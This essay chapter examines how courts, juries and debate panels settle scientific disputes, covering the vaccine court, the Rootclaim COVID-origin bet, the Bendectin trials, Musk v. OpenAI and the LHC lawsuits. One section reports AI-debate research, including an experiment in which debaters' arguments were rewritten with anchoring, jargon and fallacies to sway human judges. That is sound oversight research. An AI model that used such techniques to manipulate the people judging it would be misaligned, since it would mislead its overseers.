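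Later evidence supports the special masters' verdicts. Manufacturers had removed thimerosal from routine childhood vaccines in the United States by about 2001, and autism diagnoses continued to rise. In 2019, Danish researchers who had followed more than 650,000 children reported that those who had received MMR were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not.

The rulings did much less to change campaigners' minds. Within two weeks of the first decisions, an autism organisation led by the actors Jenny McCarthy and Jim Carrey announced that the government had "once again conceded that vaccines cause autism". Left Brain Right Brain's *Did you think that was it?* (2009) called this claim wrong in both fact and inference. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had promoted the claimed link for years, became US health secretary. That November the Centers for Disease Control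 and Prevention (CDC), an agency in his department, rewrote its web page on the subject to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do.

The court may have kept some people from believing in the link, though nobody can say how many. But the proceeding was badly placed to persuade doubters, because the federal government was the defendant, federal officials decided the case, and any award would have come from a federal fund. A parent who already suspected the government of hiding the harm had an easy reason to dismiss the result, however careful the reasoning. The court did do its job, which was to decide who should receive compensation.

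### The $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

The third hearing came out of a private bet. Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by putting a probability on each piece of evidence. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions in a debate before judges both sides accepted. Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer with no debating experience, bet against its conclusion that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory, although the sum was a large part of what he owned.

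Scott Alexander watched the debate and described it in *Practically-A-Book Review* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with an MIT doctorate and experience in mathematical virology. The contestants paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three video sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half, then answered questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, spoke for Wilf's side on genetics.

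Miller's case started with the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The first five confirmed patients had links to it, as did about half of the next 40. Stalls there sold raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Only about one in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked at the market, so Miller thought it very unlikely that an outbreak from a laboratory would first appear there.

The other side started with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, about six miles away, which studied bat coronaviruses. Two years before the pandemic, the institute and American colleagues had proposed adding a furin cleavage site to such viruses, a feature that lets a human enzyme prepare the virus to enter cells. The COVID-19 virus has one, in a block of 12 extra genetic letters, but its known close relatives do not. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, that the proposal had assigned the engineering to the Americans,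 that the institute had no virus similar enough to start from, and that no engineer had ever used a site of this form.

Questioning sometimes completely changed the value of a piece of evidence. Wilf cited 92 suspicious pneumonias from before the first confirmed case. Miller answered that World Health Organization investigators had found those 92 themselves in Wuhan's hospital records and had rejected all of them after closer review. He also argued that cases doubled about every 3.5 days, so if the virus had started spreading four weeks earlier, eight extra doublings would have given Wuhan 256 times as many cases. Wilf replied that the virus might have spread more slowly at first.

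Both judges decided for Miller in separate written decisions, van Treuren's about 10,000 words long and Stansifer's about 30,000. Each also calculated the odds of a leak by starting with initial odds and multiplying them by a factor for each piece of evidence. A factor is above 1 if the evidence is more likely after a leak and below 1 if it is more likely after natural spread from an animal. The table groups the factors from Alexander's comparison of the estimates.

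| | Stansifer | van Treuren | Wilf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of a leak, supposing the institute was working on such a virus | 128 | 165 | 80 |
| First known cases at the market | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| New furin cleavage site | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| The site's unusual form and coding | 1 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Doubts that the institute did such work, had a suitable virus and could build on it | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
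| Everything else | 0.2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Result | about 1,300 to 1 against a leak | about 285 to 1 against a leak | about 530 to 1 for a leak |

The judges and Wilf were close on the furin cleavage site and fairly close on the starting odds. They differed most on the market and on what the institute could have done. After losing, Wilf argued that the verdict depended on the market alone, and the arithmetic partly supports him. Without the market cases, Stansifer's figures would favour a leak by about 1.5 to 1 and van Treuren's by 3.5 to 1. But if the judges had used a factor of 0.1 for those cases, at least a hundred times weaker than the ones they chose, Stansifer would still have favoured an animal origin by about 6 to 1 and van Treuren by about 3 to 1.

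Wilf discounted the market mainly because several later outbreaks, in places that had eliminated the virus, also began in seafood markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander answered that investigators had traced most of those outbreaks to infected workers or imported frozen food. These explanations can't easily apply to Wuhan in 2019, because no earlier outbreak elsewhere could have infected the workers or contaminated the food.

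Wilf also made the good point that extreme odds, such as Miller's one in 10,000, can be no more reliable than the argument that produced them. Suppose a laboratory reports a DNA match that only one innocent person in a billion would produce by chance. An innocent suspect is much more likely than that to match, because laboratories mix up samples and people plant evidence. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that he had allowed for such errors in his own numbers and Miller had not, and that the judges therefore leaned towards Miller when they averaged the two. Miller's most extreme total, about one in 10 to the power 25, was a joke in reply to Wilf's claim of 700 million to one in the other direction.

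The judges had not relied mainly on these calculations, however. Stansifer was not convinced that the method was appropriate, and included a calculation because he had criticised Wilf's. Van Treuren had also reasoned without numbers, and was relieved when the calculation gave the same answer. He wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity". The table supports his point, since it shows exactly where the three men disagree but not who is right.

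A more serious worry is that Miller won because he was better at debating. He seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf admitted in his closing argument that Miller probably knew the subject better than anyone in the world. Miller had guessed beforehand that each judge had an 80% chance of siding with him, and put his risk of losing both at 20% squared, or 4%. That calculation is valid only if the judges' errors are independent, and two people who watch the same impressive performance can easily make the same mistake. Wilf asked for any future debate to be in writing, which would make skill at live debate matter less. Alexander agreed with the change but doubted that it would have altered the result.

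Some people other than the debate's judges reached the same conclusion. A group of experienced forecasters put the chance of an animal origin at 75%, and the 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists who answered a survey also favoured it overall. The forecasters named the debate as one of ten especially interesting sources, so their estimate is not a fully independent check.

Wilf paid, but the debate did not change his mind. Rootclaim published a new analysis that put the probability of a leak higher than before, and Wilf offered a rematch, which Miller declined. The debate had more effect on some spectators. Alexander went from about even odds to 90% for an animal origin. The estimated chance of a leak on Manifold's public prediction market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* fell by 13 percentage points when the debate came out and by 12 when Alexander's article did. It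 later stood at 25%.

Evidence since the verdict has not settled the matter. Slashdot's *Scientists Again Link Covid Pandemic Origin to Wuhan Market Animals* reports a September 2024 paper in *Cell* that found traces of the virus clustered in the part of the market that also held genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals. This places the virus and the animals together but does not show that any animal was infected. Weissman (2026) disputes the analysis that points to the market and considers a laboratory origin much more probable. *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes a May 2020 American assessment that everything needed for an accidental release of a modified virus was present at the institute. The assessment bears on whether a leak was possible, and both judges had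 already started from odds that strongly favoured a leak.

### Fixed judges, narrow claims and the burden of proof

A hearing can easily fail before it starts, as Wilf's other challenges show. He also accepted a bet with Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, but a year later the two were still arguing about who should judge. He and Alexander discussed a bet on whether vitamin D helps against COVID-19 but never agreed on terms. In the aspartame case, an official chose the judges from names that all sides had put forward, and the vaccine court assigned its own special masters, so nobody could stop either proceeding by rejecting the judges. Searle and the families also had a reason to attend that the Minnesota farmers lacked. Searle needed a ruling to sell its sweetener, and the families needed one to receive compensation.

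All the judges worked mostly with measurements that others had already made, and their answers were firmest where those measurements were direct. The aspartame board gave a firm answer on brain damage, over Olney's objections, from blood levels that anyone could compare with a threshold. That counts against Mazur's view that a hearing can do without judges because only unanswerable questions are left at the end. The COVID-19 judges had the least direct evidence. Alexander writes that China killed the animals in the Wuhan market without testing any raccoon dogs for the virus, so questioning could not reveal whether any of them had been infected. The COVID-19 verdict is therefore the least secure of the three, despite the long odds the judges gave in its favour.

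The questions were also narrower than what the public wanted to know. People who drank diet soda wanted to know about their own brains, but the board had to consider rats. The appeals court ruled on Michelle Cedillo's case, so other parents could still think their own child's case was different. Narrowing the questions made them answerable, but it also made the answers easier to ignore.

Judges who have to give an answer also need a rule for inconclusive evidence, and that rule can decide the outcome. The aspartame board withdrew the approval without finding that the sweetener had caused any tumours, and the special masters could refuse compensation without finding that vaccines never cause autism. If Olney had had to show that aspartame more likely than not caused tumours, he would have lost, since the board found only that it might. If vaccine makers had had to rule out any link to autism,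 which is roughly the standard the CDC adopted in 2025, the families' lawyers could have argued that the studies had not done so. Kantrowitz's judges would have had no such rule. They could have listed the rat tumours among the unanswered questions, but the FDA would still have had to decide whether to allow aspartame while it waited for better studies.

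## How juries judge conflicting expert testimony

American juries have chosen between opposed experts far more often than any special panel has. A lawsuit over a drug or a weedkiller can end with six to twelve local residents deciding which of two scientists to believe. The vaccine court left that decision to officials who heard such cases regularly, but most American injury claims can go to a jury. Researchers have studied juries since the 1950s and know a good deal about how jurors reason with expert evidence, but less about how often jurors get the science right, because a trial seldom reveals the true answer.

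### Hired experts and the Bendectin trials

Each side finds and pays its own experts. A family that blames a drug for a child's disability needs a scientist who will say so, because without one the judge can end the case before trial. The company hires scientists who will say the opposite. The lawyer who called an expert questions them first, and then the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. In a civil case, the family wins if the jurors think its claim is more likely true than not.

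Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, call it a paradox that the people who must evaluate expert testimony know less about the subject than the witnesses do. Hans and Saks still prefer trials to many alternatives, because legislators and review panels often have prior commitments, whereas courts try to keep people with a stake in the case off the jury. But the two sides tend to settle the clearest disputes before trial, so jurors mostly see the hard ones.

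The litigation over Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, is the standard example of what can go wrong. More than 30 million women took it between 1956 and 1983. About 3% of all babies have a serious birth defect, so about 900,000 of those pregnancies would have ended with an affected child even if the drug had no effect. About 2,000 families sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow.

The families' experts relied on cell tests, high-dose animal studies, Bendectin's chemical resemblance to substances that cause birth defects, and new analyses of other researchers' data. The company relied on epidemiology, which compares the children of women who took the drug with those of women who didn't. By the early 1990s, it could cite more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused malformations.

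In 1985 a federal jury in Cincinnati heard hundreds of the claims together and found for the company. The judge had limited the trial to whether the drug caused birth defects and kept visibly disabled children out of the courtroom. Juries that heard individual families' cases sometimes found for the family. Juries in Washington awarded $750,000 in 1983 and $95 million in 1987, and one in Texas awarded more than $33 million in 1991. Judges later overturned all three awards.

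Sympathy for the children is the obvious explanation, and the Cincinnati verdict fits it, but that was only one jury. It also heard nothing about the company's conduct, which could have made other jurors angry enough to doubt the company's science. The law professor Joseph Sanders, who analysed the testimony in *From Science to Evidence* (1993), put more weight on the form of the trial. Each side calls a handful of experts, so 30 published studies and a few unpublished reanalyses can take up similar amounts of time, and the dispute looks evenly balanced to the jury. This could happen in any hearing that gives two sides equal time, including a science court.

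The later evidence favours the company. Birth defects did not become rarer in the United States after Merrell Dow withdrew the drug, and in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new pill with the same two active ingredients.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Lower courts threw out the case of Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two boys born with defective limbs, because their experts' methods failed a 1923 test that required general acceptance among scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test with Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which makes the trial judge responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony from the jury. The Court suggested that judges ask whether the claim can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives a wrong answer, and whether specialists accept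 it. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to deal with "shaky but admissible" testimony.

The case went back to a federal appeals court, which excluded the boys' experts again in 1995. Its judges complained that although they were "largely untrained in science", they now had to resolve disputes between respected scientists. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled in *Joiner* that appeals courts should defer to the trial judge on whether to admit an expert, a change that Jurs considers perhaps even more important than *Daubert*. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same scientist and both be upheld. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the side calling an expert has to show that the testimony is probably reliable.

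Hans and Saks doubt that judges screen experts well. Their worst example is Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a Texas jury convicted of murdering his children by setting fire to their house. Arson experts told the jury that certain marks proved the fire was deliberate. Nobody had tested whether such marks distinguish arson from accident, and a month after the conviction a leading fire investigators' organisation published a summary of tests showing that they do not. Texas executed Willingham twelve years later. His trial predated *Daubert*, but Hans and Saks found that even after that ruling no court had excluded bite-mark identification, which also lacks a tested basis.

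When a judge admits weak expert testimony by mistake, the decision to admit it may also make it more convincing. In an experiment by N. J. Schweitzer and Saks, people rated expert evidence as better and more persuasive when they believed it had passed a judge's screening than when they read it outside a trial. This gives some support to Dorothy Nelkin's worry about the false authority of a science court, at least when people know only that an official has admitted the evidence.

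### Comparing juries with judges

Researchers have mainly checked juries by asking the judge in the same trial what verdict they would have given. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel did this in the 1950s for the Chicago Jury Project and published the results in *The American Jury* in 1966. Judges reported on 3,576 criminal trials and agreed with the jury in 78% of them. In 19% the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted, and in 3% the judge would have acquitted a defendant whom the jury convicted. According to Hans's research review *Juries Judging Science* (2025), judges and juries also agreed in 78% of civil trials, but their disagreements there did not favour either side.

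In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues published a partial replication of Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*, using felony trials from courts in four places. They found almost the same rate of agreement between judge and jury. Disagreement was most common where the evidence was ambiguous, and they found little sign that complex evidence made it more likely. If jurors could not follow technical evidence, one would expect them to disagree with the judge more often as the evidence became more complex.

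In Kalven and Zeisel's study, judges would have convicted in 83% of cases and juries convicted in 67%. A judge and a jury who ignored the evidence and convicted at those rates would agree about 61% of the time, so the 78% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. Judges are also a doubtful standard for scientific questions. Hans reports that only 7.35% of federal judges majored in science or technology, and that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as everyone else. A judge and a jury who both believed the arson experts in Willingham's case would have agreed on the wrong verdict.

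Comparing verdicts with the judgments of neutral specialists is a better test of juries. In medical malpractice research, physicians with no stake in a case confidentially reviewed the care that a jury had also judged, and Hans and Saks say that the physicians and juries generally agreed. That is good evidence that jurors can follow technical testimony. But a malpractice jury usually decides whether a doctor met an accepted standard, so the specialists reviewing the case do not usually disagree about the science itself.

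Juries can also disagree with each other. Hans describes the trials over Roundup, a weedkiller that users blame for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, in which some juries have found for the users and others for the manufacturer. The verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because the users used different amounts of the product. But whether the main ingredient can cause the disease at all is a question with one answer, and no verdict settles it for the next trial. After one user won, the judge in the case wrote that the jury was "still out" on that question.

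### Inside the jury room

For a long time almost nobody could watch real juries deliberate. In 1955 researchers recorded several juries in a federal court, and according to Devine's *Jury Decision Making*, the protest was so strong that the federal government and most states banned access to the jury room. Arizona made an exception decades later. Its courts had begun letting jurors question witnesses and discuss the evidence during the trial, and its supreme court wanted to know the effects. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues videotaped the deliberations in fifty civil trials. According to the American Bar Foundation (2007), they promised that only researchers would see the tapes, and 95% of the jurors agreed to take part.

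In *Juror Questions During Trial*, Diamond and Rose used this material to study what jurors wanted to know. The questions for experts were mostly attempts to understand the substance of difficult evidence, and few came from jurors trying to prove a point. Jurors also "cross-checked" the witnesses, comparing their accounts to decide whom to believe and what was plausible. The answers added to jurors' understanding without dominating the deliberations. Members of the Cambridge review board seem to have worked in a similar way.

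Ivković and Hans reached a compatible conclusion in *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, based on interviews with 55 jurors in seven civil trials. The jurors considered an expert's qualifications and motives as well as the content and clarity of the testimony. Interviews are weaker evidence than recordings, since a juror who relied on a witness's manner may not know it or may not want to say so, though the recorded Arizona jurors knew about the cameras, which may have made them more careful.

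*Jury Decision Making*, a shorter review that shares Devine's title, reports that jurors generally understand judges' instructions poorly and that comprehension scores below 50% are not uncommon. Those instructions include the burden of proof, so a jury could understand both experts and still reach the wrong verdict because it misunderstood how sure it had to be.

### Credentials and prior opinions

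In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether exposure to an industrial chemical had made a man ill. They varied one scientist's qualifications and how complicated his testimony was. Stronger qualifications made him more persuasive when his testimony was complicated, but made little difference when it was simple.

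Relying on credentials is sensible for jurors who cannot follow the argument, as long as better-qualified experts are more likely to be right. In a trial they often aren't, because each side looks for an expert with a good record. Hans and Saks point out that if both sides find one, credentials no longer help jurors choose between them. They also note that lay people may pay little attention to whether anyone has tested a claim, and may rely instead on the witness's background and experience. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes a 2016 experiment in which people rated identical forensic evidence as stronger when a highly experienced examiner presented it.

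Complexity does not always give an expert an advantage, however. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, by Diamond and Casper, reports a simulated price-fixing case in which the expert estimated damages either with a statistical model or by comparison with a concrete benchmark. The complex testimony did not overpower the jurors. Jurors also followed a judge's instruction more often when someone explained the reason for it, which suggests that they were thinking about what they heard.

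Jurors' existing opinions may also affect how they judge evidence. Hans and her collaborators ran a mock trial about DNA from hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt. People who worried about the dangers of science understood the evidence less accurately, while enthusiasm about its promise made no measurable difference. In an older experiment, people read two studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, one finding that it does and one that it does not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study on their own side more convincing, and they disagreed more after reading both.

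Education does not fix this. Hans cites research in which people with more scientific knowledge were more biased when evaluating information about climate change. Judges and law students also rated research on capital punishment more highly when its results matched their views. This is also a problem for the science court's scientist judges.

### Whether an opposing expert helps

The Supreme Court's trust in "contrary evidence" depends on the idea that an opposing expert helps jurors see the flaws in bad science. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Their mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence expert's research was either well designed or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or an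 expert who explained what was wrong with the defence expert's methods.

Opposing experts made the jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general. The court had hoped they would damage the credibility of flawed research much more than that of sound research. The jurors also convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods. Psychologists distinguish this kind of general scepticism from sensitivity to the quality of the research.

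Hans and Saks repeat the warning that a battle of experts may leave jurors doubting both sides. That doubt hurts whichever side needs its expert to be believed. In Levett and Kovera's trial, that was the defence. In a lawsuit over a drug, it would be the family suing, which has the burden of proof. A company with weak science could therefore win by hiring an expert to disagree, without showing that the family's expert was wrong.

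The experiment directly tests whether an adversary procedure does what it is supposed to do, and its results do not support the usual assumption. But they do not show that cross-examination is useless. The jurors in the experiment read a transcript alone, whereas real jurors can watch a witness struggle with a question and discuss it with other people. The Arizona jurors' cross-checking also looks more discerning than general doubt.

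### Reforms to the trial

Arizona's changes are among the cheapest available. They let jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the evidence during the trial, so jurors can say what they don't understand while there is still time to explain it. Hans recommends all three, along with short tutorials on the science. Better explanations would also help. Hans and Saks cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's advice to express numbers as counts of people instead of conditional probabilities. For example, "of 1,000 people without the disease, 50 will test positive" is easier to use than "the false positive rate is 5%".

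Federal judges have also long had the power to appoint neutral experts, but they rarely use it, partly because it seems to take the case out of the parties' hands. The best-known example came from lawsuits claiming that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system. Juries had made several multimillion-dollar awards when Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of the cases, appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996. The panel reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support the claim. Lawyers on both sides could question the scientists, so the procedure combined a committee's report with cross-examination.

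Neutral experts could reduce the impression of an even contest that Sanders described, since they can tell the jury how much evidence supports each side. But they also bring back Nelkin's problem of false authority. If people trust testimony more because a judge admitted it, they will probably trust it even more if a judge chose the witness, and a panel's mistakes would then be hard to rebut.

Australian courts have made the most use of a different arrangement, concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts meet before the hearing without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. This step closely resembles Mazur's written exchange between scientists in the New York power line dispute. The experts then testify side by side, and the judge takes them through the list of disagreements. Each can comment on the other's answers and question the other directly,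 so the person best able to find a technical weakness can ask about it. But an expert who is good at conversation may still do better than one who is right. Courts mostly use the arrangement when a judge decides without a jury, so it has not been tested much on lay people.

Other proposals would change who decides the case. American scholars have suggested juries with relevant training and judges with scientific expertise, and Jurs wants Congress to create a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the most complex technical cases. He argues that it would give more accurate and consistent results than generalist courts. Unlike Kantrowitz's science court, it would also decide who wins the lawsuit, so it could compel the parties to attend.

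### People judging two AI debaters

Jury researchers usually don't know the right verdict. AI researchers have run similar experiments, for a different purpose, in which they know the right answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, because defending a false claim should be harder than exposing it. If that is true of AI debaters, it is some reason to think it could be true of human experts too.

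In early experiments, debate helped judges choose the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about a story that the judges were not allowed to read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Its human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

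Judging was easier in both experiments than in a trial, because the answer was in the story and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real disputes by using claims about COVID-19. Debate improved judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser. The gain was about 5 points for judges who began with sceptical views of mainstream science and 15 for the others, which fits the research on jurors' prior opinions.

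An October 2026 experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, was less encouraging. Inspired partly by courtrooms, they chose four detective stories with known solutions and had one language model accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its argument and replied to the other, and neither could invent facts.

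The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular weakness in human judgement. Some versions introduced favourable information early to anchor the judge's view. Others were longer than necessary, full of technical-sounding language, or built on logical fallacies. The researchers applied each method sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the incorrect one. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

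On average, the rewriting moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though the facts of the story were the same. The four methods had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges for each to show that any one of them worked on its own. Only 30% of judges could say which side had been manipulated, and 48% of them chose that side, compared with 63% of the other judges.

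Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, with the true side going first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may be because two of the stories were harder.

The rewriting probably had a larger effect in this study than it would in a hearing, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, which selects for effective rewrites. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was replying to the original argument and could not, as a good cross-examiner would, point out the new fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. On the other hand, the rewriting was not tailored to individual judges, while an advocate in a real trial can adapt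 to the jury.

Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling everyone to concentrate on it might not help as much, because better judges may already be the ones who do so. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to check each side's evidence, logic and replies before they decide, and note that such checklists have made real judges' decisions more consistent.

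### AI risk before a jury in *Musk v. OpenAI*

In 2026 a jury heard an expert testify about the dangers of AI, although it did not have to decide anything about those dangers. Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to testify about the risks of AI. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him.

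According to *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Russell planned to testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks of misuse and malfunction unless people learn to understand and control it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks, and that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody dealt with them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three opinions and excluded the fourth.

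The argument over the fourth was about probabilities. According to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had estimated a 1% to 3% chance per year, over ten years, that such an AI would threaten humanity's existence. That comes to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer said the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates and did not adopt them. The judge ruled that an expert cannot simply pass on what other people have said outside court. She added that, insofar as the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice far outweighed its value as evidence.

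Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on the technology, according to eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). His fee was $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He told the nine jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and users who become emotionally attached to chatbots, and said that whichever company first developed artificial general intelligence would have a growing lead over the others. Punto Informatico reported that OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that he was not assessing the company's structure or its particular safety policies.

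The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Musk could still explain his motives, so he testified to his own "extreme concerns" about AI risk and said that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year. The jury therefore heard a forecast from a party with billions of dollars at stake, but not the opinion of a professor who would have had to defend it under cross-examination.

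On 18 May the jury found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Thubron (2026) reported in *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial after jury says he waited too long* that the verdict was advisory and that the judge accepted it. Even if he had sued in time, the jury would have had to decide only whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and whether the defendants had unfairly enriched themselves.

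The judge did not rule that catastrophic AI risk is too speculative for any court. Musk's side had conceded that Russell did not endorse the numbers, so she never had to examine a method for producing them. In the same order, she did examine the method of another of Musk's experts, C. Paul Wazzan, who estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI called the estimate unreliable, but she admitted it because Wazzan had explained the four factors he used and how they led to the range, and she left its weaknesses for cross-examination. A witness offering a probability of catastrophe would need at least to make their own estimate and explain its steps, and would still have to persuade the judge that the number would inform the jury more than frighten them.

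## Lawsuits claiming that a particle collider could destroy the Earth

The judge in *Musk v. OpenAI* could keep the chance of an AI catastrophe out of her courtroom because the case did not depend on it. A lawsuit filed in federal court in Hawaii in 2008 was entirely about a possible catastrophe. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, because they thought it might destroy the Earth. The collider smashes together two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring so that physicists can study the debris. CERN, the European laboratory that built it, designed it for collisions seven times as energetic as those of its nearest rival, so there was no record of accidents to consult.

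### How a collider might destroy a planet

A black hole is matter so compressed that nothing escapes its gravity. In 2001 theorists showed that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, the new collider might be powerful enough to make microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes evaporate, and physicists expected these to do so at once. Critics feared that one might survive, settle inside the Earth and grow by swallowing the matter around it.

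The other main fear concerned strange matter. Atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a small, negatively charged clump of it made in a collider, called a strangelet, might attract nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

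Physicists' main reply was that such collisions happen all the time. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many of them with more energy than any collider can supply. According to *lhc sicherheit*, a page from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, cosmic rays have already caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million collider programmes would, without destroying the planet.

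The cosmic-ray argument has a gap because cosmic rays strike particles at rest. Whatever they make keeps moving at great speed and might pass through the planet, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have vanished long ago, but astronomers can still see them. CERN's safety group relied on this work. In *LSAG Report German*, the German version of the group's report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues found no risk from black holes, strangelets or two other hypothetical objects.

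### The case in Hawaii

Sancho and Wagner filed their complaint on 21 March 2008 without a lawyer. They sued the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN, claiming that switching on the collider would violate the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" in advance, so even a victory would only have obliged the American government to write a report.

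In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered whether U.S. funding and control were enough to make the collider a federal project. U.S. agencies had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and the United States had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Earlier courts had held that 10% of a project's funding was too little to make it federal. On 26 September, Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She had received CERN's safety report and a brief from three physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, but did not have to decide whether they were right. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and that it belonged in the political process.

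Wagner appealed. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing, the right to bring a case. To have standing, a person must show a credible injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. They added that the lack of an environmental study would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and that a ruling against the American government would have no effect on CERN, which nobody had properly served with the complaint.

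The government had also argued, as Tan explains on a law journal's blog, that Wagner and Sancho's injury was not personal to them because the collider could harm them only by destroying the whole world. By that reasoning, nobody could sue over a danger that everyone shares, however strong the evidence for it. The appeal judges did not need to rely on this argument.

### The European complaints

A Swiss court dismissed a parallel suit in 2008 because treaties protect CERN from legal action in the countries that host it. Opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the collider while it considered their complaint. According to Science 2.0's *stop cern euro court action slips and slides forward*, the court refused within three days and gave no reasons.

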